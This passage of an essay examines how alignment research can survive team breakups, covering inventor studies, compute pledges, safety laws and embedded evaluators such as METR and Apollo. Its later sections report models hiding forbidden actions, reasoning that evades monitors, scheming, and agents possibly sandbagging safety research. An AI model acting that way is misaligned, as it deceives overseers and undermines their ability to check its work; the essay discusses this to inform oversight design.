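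Inventors who stop patenting may still work in research. Some may have become managers, or begun testing drugs in patients, which produces fewer patents than discovering them. Buyers also choose which companies to acquire, and a company may be for sale because its research is running out of promising ideas. Ornaghi and Cassi controlled for the companies' finances and matched inventors by their patent histories, but a patent history does not show whether a scientist's next project was likely to work.

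Acquisitions seemed to protect teams in the bankruptcy study and damage them here. The two results are compatible because a bankrupt company might have been liquidated without a buyer, while a healthy drug company would probably have continued its research.

Ornaghi and Cassi also take no position on whether the damage came from buyers deliberately ending competing research or just handling the merger badly. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, who argued that 5 to 7 percent of drug industry acquisitions were made solely to stop the other company's project. In such cases, the buyer wanted output to fall, as Philip Morris did when it closed its nicotine laboratory.

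### Who leaves when the money stops

A team can also lose people while its leader, laboratory and research questions stay the same. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* found that interrupted grants drove laboratory staff out of research. A funding lapse of more than 30 days raised their chance of not working in the United States by roughly 40 percent, compared with people whose funding continued.

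Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were the most likely to leave. Staff who still had US jobs earned about 20 percent less than those whose funding had continued. Senior scientists can often wait for the next grant on a university salary, but a trainee whose contract ends has to find other work. A short funding gap may therefore have little effect on a laboratory's papers at first but still leave it without people to succeed its senior scientists, as happened in firearm injury research over a much longer period.

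The comparison is fairly convincing because delays in Congress or at the agency cause many lapses, and those delays have little to do with a laboratory's quality. But the findings come from biomedical research at universities. An AI safety researcher who loses a job can probably find another well-paid one quickly, although it may be in a different kind of AI work.

### When a whole field collapses

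Some agendas fail even when their teams stay together, because other scientists stop believing in them. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang and colleagues looked for early signs of this in more than 28,000 subfields of biomedicine. They measured how far each subfield's ideas had spread to people outside its founders' network of collaborators and to research on other subjects. Subfields whose ideas had spread less widely than their popularity would suggest were more likely to suffer a sudden drop in attention later.

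One of Kang and colleagues' examples is research on stem cells that were supposed to repair the heart. It attracted great interest for years, then collapsed after investigators found falsified data in papers from a leading laboratory. Kang and colleagues compare this pattern to a financial bubble, in which a small group of people who trust one another can push an idea's reputation well above what the evidence supports. Scientists with no stake in the idea are more likely to notice that it doesn't work. Cancer immunotherapy, by contrast, spread much more widely and lasted.

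The result is a correlation, so persuading outsiders to cite a weak field would not necessarily save it. The result is also awkward for alignment research, much of which comes from a small community whose members know one another. Narrow diffusion may mean that few outsiders have tested the ideas, or that outsiders can't test them because the experiments need a company's unreleased models. Weak-to-strong generalization is an exception, since outsiders can test it cheaply.

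### Staying with a topic can be expensive

Researchers do not always do better by continuing their earlier work. Baghai and colleagues found that inventors who moved to a different area of technology after a bankruptcy lost less output than those who stayed in the same one. Inventors who had invented for a wide range of uses also seemed to cope better, though that result was not statistically significant.

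The comparison does not prove that switching fields helped, because adaptable people are more likely to switch and might have done well anywhere. But switching could plausibly help, because companies sometimes go bankrupt when their technology is out of date, and an inventor who continues with that technology elsewhere keeps both the agenda and its problems. Similarly, the gain that Poege et al. found after the loss of less productive colleagues suggests that some partnerships last longer than they should.

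Team-specific skill can make this worse. People who work well together have a good reason to choose another joint project, even if a different question has become more important. When a team disbands, its members lose that skill but may become free to work on something better. The patent studies estimate the net effect for the average inventor, and it was negative for people who relied heavily on teammates. That average is weak evidence about a particular team whose method had stopped producing results.

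### What patents and papers leave out

The studies track people, so they can miss the end of an agenda if everyone who worked on it prospers. An inventor who does well in a new field looks like a success in the bankruptcy data, even if nobody finishes the old project. If all of OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had moved to product development and doubled their output, a study of this kind would have found that disbanding the team was good for research.

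Counts of published output also miss work that stays inside a company. Baghai and colleagues point out that some inventors who seemed to stop may have kept inventing and protected their results through secrecy. They see no obvious reason why bankruptcy would change that choice, but in AI safety a reorganization easily could. A team that moves closer to product development may do more testing and publish less, so its paper count would fall even if it prevented more harm. Twitter's ethics team, by contrast, rushed out papers when it expected to be cut, so a count for those months would have made it look unusually healthy.

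Patents and citations also measure the wrong kind of value. A patent is useful mainly to someone who wants to sell or control an invention. Safety research often succeeds when a company withdraws a product, delays a launch or fixes a fault before anyone notices it. NIOSH's tests of mine refuge chambers, for example, would have added very little to a patent count. Citations show which papers other researchers found useful, and that may depend more on whether the method is easy to copy than on whether it made anything safer.

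Finally, the losses take time to appear. In the German study, the effect of losing a partner was greatest about five years after the death. Jaravel and colleagues found that the losses grew over eight years, since patents from old joint work kept appearing. The delay should be shorter in AI, because AI researchers publish much faster than most inventors patent. Jaravel and colleagues did find a faster decline in technologies where new patents follow old ones quickly. But even in AI, the first papers after a team disbands may mostly reflect earlier work, as they did with Superalignment.

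## Arrangements that could keep alignment research going inside a company

An AI company can arrange for more of a research team's work to survive if the team breaks up, though it can't promise that the team will stay together. Companies already do some of this when they publish research, write safety frameworks or let outsiders examine their models. Neither California's law on advanced AI nor the EU's code of practice requires a company to keep an alignment research program.

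The table compares six arrangements by what they mainly preserve and who can withdraw them.

| Arrangement | What it mainly preserves | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and open code | Records and methods | Nobody, once the work is public |
| A precise pledge of resources | Money and equipment | The company, at some cost to its reputation |
| A safety framework with named owners | Responsibility for testing models | The company, though it may have to explain why |
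| Funding for outside researchers | People and their tacit knowledge | The funder |
| Open terms for departing staff | Former members' freedom to speak and continue | The company, for people who have not yet signed |
| Outside assessors | An informed audience | The company, when the agreement ends |

### Publication and open code

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens shows which concepts a language model is representing partway through its calculations. The original version averages measurements from many positions in a text, including some that add mostly noise. The new one sorts the model's internal activity into clusters, measures each separately, and learns to ignore most of the clusters that give poor readings. Researchers can use it in place of the old lens without changing anything else. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released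 the code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration.

If Anthropic closed its interpretability team, an outsider could take over this project the next day. The series also includes minor findings that the team is unlikely to write a paper about, and the team asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. These notes record a little of what researchers usually tell only their colleagues.

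Publication works well for the lens because outsiders can try it on models anyone can download. It helps much less with an experiment on an unreleased model, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for continuing the work. Oak Ridge's reports on molten-salt reactors were public for decades before anyone used them to build a new program.

### Pledges that outsiders can check

OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute was nearly impossible to check because it had no schedule and did not say which teams' use would count. A better pledge would state the amount of compute for each quarter, in a fixed unit such as hours on a particular chip, and list the teams that could use it. An auditor could then compare the pledge with the company's usage logs after three months.

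The pledge should also specify what happens to the alignment allocation as the company grows. If a company doubles its total compute every year but keeps the amount for alignment fixed, alignment's share falls from 20 percent to 5 percent in two years.

A company could also publish how many requests for extra compute it refuses, since refusals were the clearest sign of trouble at Superalignment. A similar arrangement already exists for outside researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit research lab will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected the lab's conclusions.

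No leading AI company appears to have made a pledge this precise. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei announced a push to "redouble efforts on our safety and alignment work", but the quoted passage gives no figure.

Anthropic has been more exact about results than about resources. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. By January 1, 2027, an internal method was to match or beat everyone in that program at defeating Anthropic's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Readers can check the deadline and the test,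 but Anthropic judged its own success.

Dated goals suit some research better than others. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in this goal because it already had a technical approach in mind. Nobody has a comparable approach to supervising an AI much smarter than people, so a company that measured itself only by dated goals might neglect that problem. Anthropic can also change its goals, but it keeps the old versions in a public archive, where outsiders can see what it dropped.

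### Safety frameworks with named owners

A written framework can keep a procedure going after a team disbands, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did in August 2026. It is most useful when it names the person or job responsible for each task, so that employees and regulators know whom to ask if the work stops. But a framework can still name a job that no longer exists, which may have happened with OpenAI's Head of Preparedness.

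Frameworks also mostly describe tests and decisions. To protect research, a framework would have to list the unsolved questions, give each one an owner, and require the company to name a successor when that person leaves.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and explain any major change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send to the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

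The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Developers can show how they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. The code comes closer than California's law to protecting research, because signatories promise to assign responsibility for managing risks and to provide enough staff, money and compute to do it. But each company makes the initial judgment about what is enough, and these duties concern the risks of its own models and do not require it to work on unsolved problems.

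A company could therefore close its alignment research team, keep enough people to run the tests in its framework, and still comply with both. The EU code does create some indirect pressure to fund research, because a signatory should release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and that will be hard to show if existing tests stop working on newer models. But the company might instead buy a method from somebody else or settle for weaker evidence.

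A company could commit itself to a research program by writing it into the framework it publishes under California law. Dropping the program without changing the framework would then arguably break the law, and the company would have to publish a reason for changing the framework. This commitment would be much weaker than the budget language that protects NIOSH's mining staff by place and date, but it would make the program harder to end quietly.

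Legislators could go further and require every large developer to maintain an alignment research program. They would then have to define such research strictly enough that a company couldn't relabel ordinary product testing, and a strict definition might force researchers to continue with a method that had failed. Requiring companies instead to publish a research plan, and to report each year what they had stopped and why, would avoid most of these problems.

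### Research at universities, nonprofits and government institutes

When several organizations study the same question, the work can continue even if one of them reorganizes. OpenAI tried to spread alignment research beyond the company with a $10 million grant program in 2023. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic also has a fellowship program, through which Ayonrinde led the work on the improved lens.

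Outside funding mainly keeps people in the field who can do the research and teach it to others. A company that wanted to restart an agenda could hire them, whereas too few new firearm researchers had been trained by the time federal money returned.

The main weakness of relying on outsiders is that they often can't run the largest experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example involving gpt-oss, a model OpenAI planned to let anyone download. To estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it, OpenAI trained copies to be more dangerous. It thought few organizations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this, so it asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for not adopting some of their recommendations.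 The review was valuable, but it depended on a team inside OpenAI to run the experiments.

Outside funding can also stop suddenly. A company that cuts its own team to save money may cut its grants in the same month, and a government institute depends on its budget and on whoever is in power. Several independent funders, each committing money for a few years, would protect the research better.

### What former staff may say and continue

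OpenAI stopped enforcing most of its bans on criticism in 2024 but kept its claim to confidential research. California's law now adds some protection for employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not stop them from reporting certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

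These rules help someone who wants to warn an official about a danger, but not a researcher who wants to finish an experiment at a new employer. That researcher needs permission from their former company to use unpublished results.

OpenAI's agreements with outside testers contain a confidentiality clause that could be adapted for employees. In excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the duty ends two years after the company shares the information, except for trade secrets. Victor DeNoble's agreement with Philip Morris had no end date. A two-year limit would let former alignment researchers describe methods and failed experiments while they were still somewhat useful, even if the models involved were out of date. But the exception could remove much of the benefit, because a company might call almost any training method a trade secret.

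A faster solution would be for the company and the departing researcher to agree on a list of projects the researcher may continue and results they may publish. The company could leave out anything that would help attackers or competitors. No leading AI company appears to have promised this to its staff.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR had started work inside the company. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they have company equipment and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove some sensitive information.

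Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of this approach, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they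 have to take on trust, though they can't check the reasoning themselves.

Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is correct, and it weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot remove.

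There is better evidence that METR's judgment is independent. In May, before its staff moved in, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since.

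### Four organizations at OpenAI

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of each job.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
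| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes as the project progresses |

Under the common rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research says OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits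 of its work in public.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish those results. The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI's most dangerous model is one it hasn't released, the public will learn nothing about it from this assessment.

The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee-level" access Sam Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

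The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. But the terms are better than they were a year earlier, when sample contracts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### Why assessment doesn't replace research

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or disproving a developer's safety claims. If an assessor disproves a claim, researchers still have to look for a way to make the model safer or the test more reliable.

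METR's review in May, for example, recommended a larger survey with more precise questions, which Anthropic's staff would have to run. One of Apollo's questions at OpenAI could lead to a much harder task. Apollo is checking whether a model that planned to subvert its developers would reveal this in its reasoning. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If Apollo finds that monitors would miss such a plan, OpenAI will need another way to detect it, and a team on a four-month assignment is unlikely to have time to develop one.

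Some assessors also do research. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly tested training meant to prevent models from scheming, and Goodfire's staff are supposed to help fix problems during training as well as report them. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work will be much less useful if few of them remain.

Assessors could still help protect a research agenda by reporting when it stops. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies follow their safety commitments. If Anthropic promised its alignment researchers a set amount of compute each quarter, METR's team would be well placed to check whether the researchers had received it.

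### Anthropic's interpretability team changed its aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. A promise to keep the team would not have prevented that change.

Lindsey gives good reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text have improved faster. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so the company needs people who can work out the model's internal reasoning at the time.

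The team still does basic research on how models reason and how training on one task changes their behavior on others. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. The long-term question has therefore lost much of its support at two of the companies best equipped to study it, even though neither disbanded its team.

A rule that forced either team to continue would probably have been a mistake, because the researchers had concluded that other work was more useful. One could reasonably ask a company to announce and explain such a change, and to publish enough of the unfinished work for others to continue it. Lindsey's post announces and explains the change, and the team's published papers and code give others some of what they would need to continue.

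### Can AI agents carry on the work?

A company might also expect AI agents to continue an agenda after its researchers leave. Agents at Anthropic have produced strong results on alignment problems that a computer can score, and they can work on many projects at once.

An agent might do poor safety research without saying so. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that reading models' reasoning had let outside assessors identify cases of scheming or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse when it detects a test. Those cases came from evaluations, so they don't show that agents would hold back on research. But a company that relied on agents would have to consider the possibility.

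If agents did hold back, the company could appear to be continuing an agenda when it wasn't making much progress. The agents would use their share of compute and produce reports, so the company would seem to have kept a pledge measured in chip-hours. Poor work is easiest to notice when there is a clear score. On an open-ended question, such as which danger to study next, the company would need experienced people to judge whether a disappointing result came from a hard problem or a poor attempt.

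Companies can look for this problem by giving agents matched safety and capabilities tasks and by having people repeat a sample of the agents' experiments. Both checks need staff who know the research well, and a company that has disbanded its alignment team may no longer have enough of them.
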